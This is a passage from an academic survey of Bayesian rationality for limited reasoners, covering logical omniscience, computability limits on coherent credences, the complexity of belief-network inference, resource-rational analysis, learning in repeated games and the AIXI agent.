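With other starting credences, learning that H entails E could lower credence in H, so the model shows how old evidence can support a new theory but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model also needs extra rules to make the basic sentence "H entails E" behave like a claim about entailment. For instance, someone certain of both H and "H entails E" should be certain of E.

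Eells objected that Garber's reasoner still has to know too much logic. It must be certain of every truth that depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not". Some of these truths are extremely complicated. A truth table for a sentence built from 50 basic sentences has 2^50 rows, or about a quadrillion. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (2020), add that Garber misidentifies why people miss logical truths. He restricts the reasoner's language, but people miss these truths because they have limited resources for reasoning in the language they have.

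### What the axioms of arithmetic leave open

A reasoner with unlimited powers knows every logical truth by definition, but it can still be unsure about arithmetic.

Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, implies that if these axioms are consistent, some sentences of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Suppose a program derives one consequence of the axioms after another and stops if it finds a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "this program never stops". If the axioms are consistent, G is true but can't be proved from them.

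The axioms don't rule out G or its negation, so we can consistently add either one to them. Suppose a reasoner considers two possibilities, one extension of the axioms that includes G and one that includes its negation, and gives each a credence of 0.5. Every consequence of the axioms holds in both and gets credence 1, so the reasoner is coherent and knows everything that follows from the axioms. But its credence in G is 0.5, and further deduction from the axioms can't change that.

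We could instead allow only possibilities in which the numbers are the ordinary whole numbers. G would then be true in every possibility and have credence 1. So how much mathematics an ideal reasoner knows depends partly on which possibilities we allow.

For a computable reasoner, there is a further obstacle. No computable credence function can be coherent and also certain of the Peano axioms. To prove this, suppose that a program could compute such credences to any required precision. We could then use it to accept or reject every sentence of arithmetic:

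1. List all the sentences in a fixed order.
2. Take the next sentence, S, and let C be the conjunction of everything accepted so far. C has positive credence, and Cr(C) = Cr(C and S) + Cr(C and not-S), so at least one of the two terms is positive.
3. Compute both terms more and more precisely until one is definitely above 0. If it is the term with S, accept S. Otherwise, accept not-S.
4. Return to step 2.

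Before we have accepted anything, C can be any logical truth. If the first sentence has credence 0.5, for example, we can accept it. If the conjunction of the first and second sentences has credence 0, then the conjunction of the first sentence and the negation of the second has credence 0.5, so we accept the negation.

Step 3 always ends, so we eventually decide every sentence. The accepted sentences never contradict one another, because their conjunction has positive credence at every stage and a contradiction has credence 0. They include all the Peano axioms, because the negation of an axiom has credence 0 and can never pass step 3. So the procedure produces a consistent completion of the axioms.

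But no program can produce one, and the proof is similar to Turing's for the halting problem. If a program prints 1 and stops when run on its own text, the Peano axioms prove that it does. If it prints 0 and stops, they prove that it doesn't print 1. If a program could produce a completion, we could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and checks whether the completion accepts the sentence "this program prints 1 and stops when run on its own text". The contrary program prints 0 if the completion accepts the sentence and 1 if it rejects it, then stops.

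When the contrary program runs on its own text, it prints either 0 or 1. If it prints 0, the completion accepts the statement that the program prints 1, but the axioms prove that it doesn't. If it prints 1, the completion rejects that statement, but the axioms prove it. In both cases the completion contradicts the axioms it contains, so it is inconsistent.

Being slightly unsure of the axioms doesn't avoid the contradiction. Robinson arithmetic, a weak fragment of Peano arithmetic, has only seven axioms but is strong enough for the same proof. If the conjunction of these axioms had any positive credence, we could start the procedure with it and reach the same contradiction. A coherent computable reasoner must therefore give the conjunction credence 0. One such reasoner is certain that there is only one number, so that 1 + 1 = 1. It can check any sentence about this one-number world mechanically,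 but it is useless for ordinary arithmetic.

A computable reasoner that does ordinary arithmetic therefore has to be incoherent at least some of the time. Logical induction, a theory published in 2016, allows for this by requiring coherence only in the limit.

None of this explains why the bettor is unsure about a digit of π. A program can calculate any digit, and the Peano axioms determine its value. The bettor just doesn't have time to calculate it, and a theory for people has to account for this kind of ignorance too.

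### Must a rational person know all of logic?

Many Bayesians keep the axioms and treat logical omniscience as an ideal that people can only approach. The philosopher Declan Smithies distinguishes ordinary standards of rationality, which don't require it, from ideal standards, which do. David Christensen, another philosopher, supports the ideal with an example that Dogramaci discusses. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she doesn't conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also believes that being near a cub is dangerous, but has no reason to think that Kelly is near one. Only Kelly is irrational in failing to conclude that Kelly is in danger. Christensen argues that a thinker who made no mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient.

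Dogramaci thinks this goes too far. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but most people have no reason to care about most theorems. He follows Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with pointless consequences. On this view, you have to believe a consequence of what you know only if it interests you, or should, and you recognise that it follows or it is simple. Dogramaci also argues that someone who follows every rule of rationality perfectly needn't have unlimited memory or speed, because "calculate faster" isn't one of those rules.

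His own solution is a set of rules for changing credences through reasoning. You don't have to be certain of every logical truth, but you should revise your credences when you learn one from a proof. This seems right about the bettor, but a rule about proofs doesn't by itself determine what the bettor should believe before finding one. Even then, a credence of 0.1 for each digit seems more reasonable than 0.9 for a favourite digit.

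Richard Pettigrew has developed Hacking's idea into a version of Bayesianism in which people can be ignorant of logical facts and learn them. In the π example, the bettor's list can include all ten digits, although nine are impossible. If a reliable friend who has done the calculation reports that the digit is odd, the bettor conditionalizes and gives each odd digit a credence of 0.2. Jaakko Hintikka had already proposed in 1975 that models of belief should include such "impossible worlds", which look possible to the believer but aren't.

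The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to include. If we allow every kind, a person can believe "it is sunny and windy" more strongly than "it is sunny". Skipper and Bjerring object that if we require the worlds to obey some weaker logic, the person becomes omniscient about that logic.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why it is hard to find a compromise. Suppose we require only that credence never drop across an obvious entailment. Let A₁ obviously entail A₂, A₂ obviously entail A₃, and so on up to A₁₀₀₀. Then

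Cr(A₁) ≤ Cr(A₂) ≤ … ≤ Cr(A₁₀₀₀).

The person must be at least as confident of A₁₀₀₀ as of A₁, even if the proof connecting them has a thousand steps and nobody has found it.

Skipper and Bjerring's answer is to model what an agent can infer with its limited resources. For example, we could expect someone who has time for three steps from A₁ to reach A₄, but not A₁₀₀₀. An agent can then be logically competent without being logically omniscient, but the model needs some account of how much reasoning a person can do.

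Elga and Rayo instead give a person several credence functions, each guiding choices in particular circumstances. Someone may be able to use their knowledge of how to spell "dreamt" when writing an essay, but not when looking for a crossword answer ending in "mt". Each credence function is coherent, and as the person's attention shifts, more obvious logical information becomes available. Because no single credence function has to respect the whole chain from A₁ to A₁₀₀₀, the person can be competent without being omniscient.

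The theory also applies to decisions about what to think about next. Elga and Rayo describe a case in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. The answer is on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look, but standard decision theory treats him as already certain of the answer, which implies that looking would be a waste of effort.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), agrees that many failures of logical omniscience are failures to use information we already have. He gives the example of explaining to his daughter why an integer is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. His daughter already knew each fact in the explanation but hadn't put them together.

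Schwarz therefore doubts that impossible worlds explain much. Suppose a chess player knows how all the pieces move but still makes a move that allows checkmate in two. It is hard to say what impossible situation they believed in. Did they think the opponent's bishop couldn't move? He finds fragmentation more promising but still too crude, because a person may be able to combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. He wants a model of how people store and retrieve information, and isn't sure that a simple one exists.

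### An ideal thinker that doubts its own logic

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that even a thinker who never makes a logical mistake may not be required to be certain of every theorem.

Christensen imagines proving a complicated theorem, T, after coffee with a friend. He checks the proof several times, his palms sweating with excitement. A trusted colleague then tells him that the friend has been secretly drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to errors in reasoning, and most of them notice nothing except sweaty palms. In fact, Christensen is among the 1% who are immune, and the proof is correct.

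The probability axioms require him to stay certain of T, but this would be irrational given what he has just learned. If affected people get half of their proofs wrong, for example, the probability that he believes a falsehood is about 0.5, so his credence in T should be no higher than about 0.5.

One might object that an agent who has proved T has also proved that he hasn't made a mistake in believing it. Christensen answers that, by the same argument, the agent could ignore any evidence, however strong, that his reasoning was impaired.

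Doubt about T also makes his credences in ordinary propositions incoherent. Suppose he gives 0.01 to not-T and 0.5 to rain tomorrow. Since T is a logical truth, "not-T or rain" is logically equivalent to "rain" and should have credence 0.5. But not-T is logically incompatible with rain, so by the addition rule "not-T or rain" should have credence 0.51.

Christensen then considers an ideal thinker that reasons perfectly but has limited evidence about the world, including itself. Such a thinker may not know that it is perfect. Never having made a mistake doesn't rule out a future one, and some impairments can't be noticed from the inside. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had argued that an ideal thinker would be certain of its own coherence, mainly because he thought of such a thinker as fully integrated and self-possessed. Christensen answers that this certainty would be irrational without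 evidence for it. Sobel also pointed out that a bookmaker could exploit any self-doubt. A coherent thinker with slight doubts would accept a bet that costs it money if it is coherent and pays enough if it isn't, so it would lose. Christensen replies that this isn't a real Dutch book, because the thinker loses only because it happens to be coherent, and not in every possibility.

An agent that doubted its reliability in general but was certain of each theorem it proved could become certain of 10,000 theorems and conclude that it had judged them all correctly. It would then have to think itself either extremely lucky or extremely reliable, and it has no independent evidence that it is so reliable. The theorems can't provide that evidence, because the agent judged them using the same reasoning whose reliability is in doubt.

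So three ideals can conflict: respecting logic, following evidence about one's own reliability, and being less confident in a conclusion when there is reason to doubt the reasoning behind it. A thinker that is certain of a logical truth T ignores the possibility that it has made a mistake, but if it is less than certain, its credences violate the probability axioms. Limited evidence can therefore make logical omniscience incompatible with honest self-assessment, even though both are part of complete clarity.

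Christensen still regards coherence as an ideal, like fuel efficiency in cars, in the sense that more of it is better if nothing else gets worse. He thinks philosophers can go on studying perfectly coherent agents by stipulating that the agents have no self-doubt, but should stop calling them ideally rational.

Christensen is more worried about conditionalization. If a coherent reasoner starts out certain of T, its credence in T is still 1 given that someone drugged its coffee. A solution like Garber's would treat "T is true" as an uncertain sentence and calculate its probability given an apparent proof and the news about the drug. But Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", and the drug could cause mistakes about those too. The resulting credence also doesn't depend on whether the proof is correct. Suppose a careful reasoner and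 a careless one reach the same conclusion and have equally good reasons to trust themselves. A Garber-style model would give them the same credence, but Christensen thinks the careful reasoner's confidence is more rational.

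## From 1990: what updating costs to compute, and whether limited reasoners should imitate the ideal

A reasoner with no doubts about logic or its own reliability still has to compute its updates, which can take an enormous amount of arithmetic. A full prior over 30 yes-or-no questions is a table with one entry for every combination of answers, or about a billion entries. A laptop can conditionalize the whole table on the answer to one question in seconds. Over 300 questions, the table has about 2 × 10^90 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a practicable reasoner can't even write it down.

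### Belief networks

Computer scientists avoid the full table by using belief networks, also called Bayesian networks. A belief network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that usually run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The nodes whose arrows point to a node are its parents. Each node has a small table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs.

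*A Polynomial Transformation from Vertex Cover Problem to Exact Inference Problem* (Tacettin, 2002) uses a network about a lawn. The sky is cloudy with probability 0.5. Rain has probability 0.8 if it is cloudy and 0.2 if not, and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.1 if it is cloudy and 0.5 if not. The grass is never wet without rain or the sprinkler. It is wet with probability 0.9 if only one of them is present and 0.99 if both are.

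Someone who sees wet grass should raise their credence that the sprinkler is on from 0.30 to 0.43. If they then learn that it rained, their credence should fall, because the rain accounts for the wet grass. The probability of rain, wet grass and a running sprinkler is 0.0891, and the probability of rain and wet grass with the sprinkler off is 0.369, so the new credence is 0.0891/(0.0891 + 0.369), or about 0.19.

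This network needs only nine numbers, and the reduction grows quickly with network size. If each of 300 variables has at most three parents, 2,400 numbers are enough. A network can solve the storage problem, but the reasoner still has to calculate posteriors from it.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact posteriors in belief networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for calculating them would give us a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can check a proposed solution quickly. Here "fast" and "quickly" mean that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for every problem in NP, though nobody has proved it.

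Cooper showed that a belief network can encode a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is as hard as anything in NP. Tacettin works through a puzzle with four unknowns, each true or false, and three conditions:

- u₁ or u₂ or u₃ is true.
- u₁ is false, or u₂ is false, or u₃ is true.
- u₂ is true, or u₃ is false, or u₄ is true.

We can turn the question of whether all three conditions can hold at once into a network. Each unknown becomes a node that is true with probability 1/2. Each condition also becomes a node, whose parents are the three unknowns it mentions. Its probability of being true is 1 if their values satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise. A last set of nodes combines the conditions, ending in a node Y that is true only if all of them hold.

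The probability of Y is then the fraction of assignments that solve the puzzle. Each condition here rules out two of the 16 assignments, and no assignment breaks more than one condition, so the probability is 10/16. In general, the puzzle has a solution if and only if the probability of Y is above 0. Building the network takes little time, so a fast method for exact inference would solve these puzzles quickly. With 300 unknowns and a single solution, the method would have to distinguish a probability of 2^-300 from 0.

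In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the answer is also NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes the two kinds of approximation they considered. One is a relative approximation, which must be within some factor of the right answer. If the right answer is 0, the estimate must be 0 too, so a relative approximation to the probability of Y would be enough to solve the puzzle.

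An absolute approximation only has to be within some fixed distance of the right answer. Suppose a fast program could estimate any posterior to within 0.49. We could give it the evidence that Y is true and ask for the credence that u₁ is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real credence is at least 0.01, so if the puzzle has any solution, it has one with u₁ true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real credence is below 0.99, so if the puzzle has any solution, it has one with u₁ false. We add that value of u₁ to the evidence and go on to u₂. After 300 estimates we have a complete assignment, which we can check quickly. If it fails, the puzzle has no solution.

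Always answering 0.5 is useless, but its error is never more than 0.5. So unless fast methods exist for every problem in NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error in every network. Huggins adds that letting the method use random numbers and occasionally fail almost certainly doesn't help.

### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems are about the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every network if, as is widely believed, NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. Updating is still easy in many networks.

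In a chain of 300 binary variables, for example, each variable might depend only on the one before it. We can calculate the second variable's probabilities from the first's with four multiplications, then discard the first's and move on to the third. The whole chain takes about 1,200 multiplications, even though it has 2^300 possible states. Hidden Markov models, in which a sequence of unseen states produces a sequence of observations, are another case we can solve efficiently, according to lecture notes from the University of Illinois. For example, the unseen states might be the sounds a speaker intends, and the observations a noisy recording.

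The relevant property of a network is its treewidth, which roughly measures how many variables the calculation has to handle at once. If it has to handle 20 at once, the largest table has about a million entries, however many variables the network contains.

Excluding extreme probabilities also makes inference easier. The puzzle network is full of 0s and 1s. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) connects the hardness of approximation to conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Without them, and with only a few observed variables, a fast randomized method can give good relative approximations. Huggins explains that, under this condition, a variable's parents may change the probability of any of its values only by a moderate factor. The lawn network violates this because the probability of wet grass can be 0. If we changed the 0 to 0.01,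 the largest factor would be 99.

Simulation shows why near-certainties cause trouble. To estimate a posterior, we could run the network forwards many times using random numbers and keep only the runs that match the evidence. This works well for the wet grass example, because the grass is wet in about 65% of runs. But if only one assignment in 2^300 solves a puzzle, in practice we would never see a run in which Y is true.

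Some hard cases are realistic. Suppose someone picks a long string of bits at random and publishes a scrambled version, using a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. After seeing the scrambled version, an ideal reasoner would assign probability only to strings that could have produced it, and so would find one immediately. Modern cryptography assumes that no reasoner with realistic computing power can do this for a typical string.

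### Minds that are supposed to approximate

Many cognitive scientists model perception, language learning and other mental abilities as Bayesian inference. Because exact inference is often infeasible, they commonly say that the brain approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that appealing to approximation is not enough.

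The search for the most probable explanation starts with a set of observations, a set of true-or-false hypotheses, and a network that connects them. The output is the combination of truth values for the hypotheses with the highest posterior probability. Doctors face this problem when several diseases could be present at once. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the best, or even one whose posterior probability is above some fixed level, such as 0.01.

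Scientists who write approximation programs may doubt this, because their programs often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the programs do well only on some of the inputs that the model allows. If people face only those inputs, the scientist should add that restriction to the model. For instance, a theory might require networks of low treewidth, which would make even exact inference feasible. The restriction also makes the theory easier to test. In a model where an observer infers someone's goals from their actions, the inference is generally hard if the person may have many goals at once, but feasible if one combination of goals is highly probable. We could check whether people struggle in the hard cases and succeed in the easy ones.

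This doesn't refute Bayesian models of the mind, which Kwisthout and colleagues expect to be useful. But it does mean that a scientist who claims the brain approximates Bayesian inference should specify for which inputs and how closely. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, doubts that the claim is even clear, since it is hard to explain what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out a different one.

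### A posterior that no program can compute

Given enough time, a program can do any calculation in a finite network. A more serious obstacle can arise when the evidence is the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a length. Every exact value may have probability 0, so the usual ratio Cr(H and E)/Cr(E) becomes 0/0, and mathematicians need a more general definition of the posterior.

Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) proved in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that, under this definition, a computable prior can have an uncomputable posterior. Their proof encodes the halting times of all programs in the prior. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) expresses such an example as a short program.

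As a simplified example, suppose a device secretly picks a computer program from a numbered list, choosing program 1 with probability 1/2, program 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. It then produces a number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. Each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that if the chosen program halts at its kth step, the kth digit is 1 with probability 2/3.

The prior is computable, because we only have to run the chosen program for k steps to find the probabilities for the kth digit. Suppose every digit is 0. If the chosen program never halts, each 0 had probability 1/2. If it halts, one of them had probability 1/3, which makes the whole sequence 2/3 as likely. Say we know that program 1 runs forever and want to know whether program 3, which has prior probability 1/8, does too. The posterior odds between program 3 and program 1 are 1 to 4 if program 3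 runs forever and 1 to 6 if it halts. Anyone who could compute such posteriors could therefore solve the halting problem.

Reading more digits doesn't solve this problem. After a million digits, we can calculate the current posterior as precisely as we like, but program 3 might halt at step two million and change the odds.

This theorem shows that a computable reasoner may be unable to conditionalize even when its prior is computable, whereas Putnam's theorem restricts which priors such a reasoner can have.

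The practical effect is limited because Ackerman and colleagues also prove that posteriors are computable in many common settings, including when the measurement has independent random error with a sufficiently smooth distribution. In the example, an error of about a thousandth would blur every digit after roughly the tenth, so a program that halts later would barely affect the reading. Their theorem mainly affects designers of probabilistic programming languages, which let users describe very general models and ask for posteriors. No such language can have an inference method that works for every model it can express.

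### Does the ideal apply to limited reasoners?

If neither people nor computers can always conditionalize, it is unclear in what sense they ought to. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, holds that the ideal rules apply to us even though we fail to follow them.

She compares ideal and nonideal epistemology to the rules of a library. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. At twenty to six she is an hour away. Given that, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because the second takes as fixed something that the first leaves open. In the same way, you ought never to forget evidence, but if you do forget some, your credences ought to fit the evidence you remember. Ideal epistemology treats none of our cognitive limits as fixed. Nonideal epistemology studies standards that most people can meet, so it treats some limits as fixed. This answers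 the complaint that ideal rules are useless to people who always break them, because there can also be rules for what to do after breaking one, as there are for late borrowers.

Carr then argues that only the ideal standards are "normatively robust", meaning that they don't depend on convention or vary with the context in ways that no fact about rationality could settle. One of her examples is an imaginary reasoner, Fictional Lagrange, who goes straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The step is valid, but we would call it a lucky guess. Drawing on earlier work by Dogramaci, Carr argues that people agree on a small set of steps that everyone can check because they need to trust one another's reasoning. A different set might have worked as well. An ideal reasoner can use every valid step, so it doesn't need such a convention.

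Carr also asks which limits should count as excuses. We ordinarily excuse a poor memory and slow calculation but not wishful thinking or confirmation bias, though the latter two are also widespread and hard to overcome. We can't be excusing the first two because they are fixed, since memory and logic improve with practice. She concludes that people draw this line by convention or redraw it to suit the occasion. She still sees value in nonideal epistemology, which she thinks needs psychology and sociology as well as philosophy and draws partly on the ideal.

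David Thorstad's 2024 reply, summarized in Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, defends bounded rationality, the view that standards of rationality should take a reasoner's limits into account. He argues that this view need not rest on convention, because it can use the same foundations as the ideal theory, such as accuracy or expected benefit. He decides which limits count by appealing to cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay the same over time. These include the capacity of working memory but not the beliefs in it at a given moment. He accepts that what is rational will then vary with people's abilities and the resources needed to use them.

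This is a principled distinction, but it may allow more than Thorstad's allies want. If some form of confirmation bias is a permanent feature of the human mind, it seems to be as excusable under the architectural test as poor memory. A defender could say that the bias is a habit the architecture allows but doesn't force on us. That would be a claim about psychology, and it might be true of some biases but not others.

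Lopez-Wild proposes a standard between these two. A rule can bind real reasoners only if some program could follow it, however much time and memory it needed. This standard is the same for everyone, so it avoids Carr's objection about depending on context. It is still consistent with the principle that we aren't obliged to do the impossible. He applies it to a dispute about infinite sums of probabilities, and asks what rule computable agents should use when they can't conditionalize.

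For people, the standard is far too lenient, because it counts an update that takes 2^300 steps as possible. It also excludes more than Lopez-Wild intends. He assumes that limited agents should have coherent credences, but no computable reasoner can be coherent and give positive credence to even a weak set of axioms for arithmetic. By his own principle, a computable reasoner who believes arithmetic can't be obliged to be fully coherent. His proposal works best as a test for rejecting rules, since a rule that passes may still be too demanding for anyone to follow.

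### Getting closer to the ideal

The philosopher Julia Staffel has developed in detail the idea that if we can't reach the ideal, we should still get as close as we can. She measures how far a person's credences are from those of a perfectly rational version of that person. On her account, if some credences move closer to the ideal and none move farther away, the person has become more rational.

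The accuracy argument for the probability axioms supports a version of this advice. If we measure both distance and inaccuracy by squared differences, moving incoherent credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones improves accuracy at every step, whatever the truth is.

But a person may be unable to make that move. Suppose a nervous passenger can't shake a credence of 0.3 that her flight will crash. Because she knows the safety record, she also has a credence of 0.999 that it won't. These add up to 1.299 instead of 1. She can't change the first credence, so she restores coherence by lowering the second to 0.7. The plane lands safely, so the change made her credences less accurate.

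| Credences | Crash | No crash | Penalty if the plane lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| After lowering "no crash" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| Nearest coherent pair | 0.1505 | 0.8495 | 0.045 |

The change removed her only incoherence but doubled her penalty. If the plane had crashed, it would have reduced the penalty from about 1.49 to 0.98, but that outcome is extremely unlikely given her evidence. The nearest coherent pair would have been better in either case, but she can't adopt it.

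Economists call this the problem of the second best. When we can't meet one condition for an ideal outcome, meeting the others may make things worse. This problem counts against the advice to remove incoherence wherever we find it. Staffel's view can handle the passenger's case, because the passenger's ideal counterpart would be nearly certain of a safe landing, so the coherent credence of 0.7 is further from the ideal than the incoherent 0.999.

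Fictional Lagrange is a harder case for Staffel. When he jumps to the conclusion that the four-square theorem is true, his credence in it reaches 1, as the ideal requires, but by ordinary standards he has become less rational. Carr concludes that the second-best state need not be the one closest to the best. She also suggests that the two views could be compatible, since hers describes the standards people actually use and Staffel's may describe better ones that they could adopt.

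Another objection is that a limited reasoner may have no ideal counterpart. In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Daoust points out that we have to compare ourselves with an ideal reasoner who has the same evidence. Otherwise we might count someone as irrational for not knowing the result of a coin toss they never saw. He uses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which about 80% of participants judged that a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose you make this mistake, learn from reading about the experiment that you reason badly about probability, and sensibly start to rely more on experts. Your ideal counterpart can't share your evidence, because it never makes such mistakes and so can't know that it has made one.

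Christensen's perfect thinker could doubt its own reliability, but Daoust is concerned with knowing for certain that one is flawed. Daoust considers limiting the advice to rules that don't depend on evidence, such as the probability axioms. That would exclude conditionalization and most of the other Bayesian rules. One could instead ask what an ideal adviser would recommend to someone with your record. She might tell you to use a calculator, though she would never need one. This seems sensible, but it means following the ideal adviser's recommendations instead of imitating her.

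### Choosing how much to think

In 2020 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a scientific method that takes the cost of thinking into account from the start, which they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher first describes the problem a mind has to solve and the ideal solution. The next step is to assume which mental operations are available and what each one costs in time or effort. The researcher then works out which strategy gives the highest value of

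expected benefit of the result − expected cost of reaching it,

and compares this strategy with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

Suppose a person has to choose between two options, one worth 100 points more than the other. Each quick mental simulation points to the better option 70% of the time, and the person picks the option that most simulations point to.

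| Simulations | Chance of choosing correctly | Net points at a cost of 3 each | Net points at a cost of 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 69.4 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 66.4 | 52.4 |

If 3 points are deducted per simulation, the best policy is to run three simulations and be wrong more than a fifth of the time. At 5 points, it is best to run only one. An observer who ignored these deductions would think the reasoner was careless and could easily have done better.

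Lieder and Griffiths explain anchoring in a similar way. People who start from an arbitrary number and adjust it towards their answer tend to stop too early, so their answer stays too close to that number. If each adjustment takes time, stopping early can save enough time to justify the small error that remains.

The method is close to Thorstad's position because researchers treat some features of the mind as fixed and work out the best use of them. Its main weakness is that the researcher chooses the costs and the available operations. With enough freedom to adjust these, a researcher could make almost any behaviour appear optimal, so the explanation is convincing only when separate evidence supports the choices. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, accepts that treating the brain as rational within its limits may be a sound research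 method, but denies that the success of such models shows that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality.

There is also a regress, because finding the best strategy is itself a problem and may be harder than the original one. A person who tried to calculate how many simulations to run could easily spend more effort on that than on running them. Supporters can reply that the researcher does the calculation, while the person acquires the strategy through evolution, learning or habit. But these processes are not guaranteed to find the best strategy, so researchers need experiments to find out how close people come to it.

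## From 1993: agents that act in, and belong to, the world they model

Predicting another reasoner is difficult because that reasoner may also be predicting you. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which Bayesians can learn to predict one another. In their model, players play the same game repeatedly. Each knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves. Each follows a strategy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each move after any history of play, and chooses the one with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs.

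The condition is that each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth, and it amounts to realizability applied to opponents. When it holds, the players' forecasts become accurate, much as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Their play then comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own.

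Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until a set round, which may never come, or until someone else defects, and will then defect for ever. The best reply to such an opponent has the same form. For instance, a patient player who is sure that the other will defect from round 10 does best to defect from round 9. Each player's actual strategy is therefore one that the other considered possible, and in the end they either both cooperate for ever or both defect for ever.

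If we add just one strategy, tit-for-tat, to this list, the list no longer contains the best reply. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so a player can do better by returning to cooperation after a defection in ways that no strategy on the list allows.

### Two players trying to outguess each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the evader wins if they differ. Suppose both players care only about the current round and neither randomizes. If each had a grain of truth about the other, each would eventually predict the other's next move with near certainty. The matcher would show the side it expected from the evader, and the evader would show the opposite of what it expected from the matcher. If both predictions were right, the coins would both match and differ, which is impossible, so at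 least one player must lack a grain of truth.

Tossing the coins avoids the contradiction, because neither player can then do better than even odds. But a Bayesian who expects the other player to toss a fair coin is indifferent between heads and tails, so has no reason to toss rather than choose a side.

There is also a computational regress, described in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). The matcher could try to predict the evader by running the evader's program. If that program works by running the matcher's, neither program ever finishes.

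A longer list of strategies doesn't help by itself. Putnam's argument shows that a player that gives weight to every computable strategy can't have computable forecasts, and its own strategy generally won't be computable either. If two such players met, each one's list would omit the other's strategy. John Nachbar, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved further impossibility results. It took 22 years to find a rich class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

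### An agent for every computable world

While game theorists were working on this problem, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter was extending Solomonoff's theory of prediction to action. He introduced the agent AIXI in 2000 and gave the theory at length in a book in 2005. In every round AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. AIXI works as follows:

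1. It starts with a positive prior weight on every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below. This includes all the computable ones.
2. After each round it conditionalizes on the observation and reward, given the actions it has taken.
3. For each available action it calculates the expected total of future rewards, assuming that it will go on choosing the best action in the light of whatever it learns. Later rewards count for less, so that the total is finite.
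4. It takes the action with the highest total.

AIXI is a Bayesian agent that has a universal prior and maximizes expected reward. Hutter proved three main results about it. AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy, or way of behaving, will bring. It is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It also gets the highest possible average reward over all environments, weighted by its own prior. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed this average as a definition of intelligence.

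These results sound stronger than they are. In 2010 Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI doesn't always learn to act optimally, even in computable environments.

### Evidence that never arrives

A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Suppose an agent can play one of two slot machines each round. Machine A always pays 0.5. Machine B either always pays 1 or never pays anything. Each round's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a steady reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 in total. If the agent's credence that B pays is 0.2, trying B once and then sticking with the better machine is worth

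0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6,

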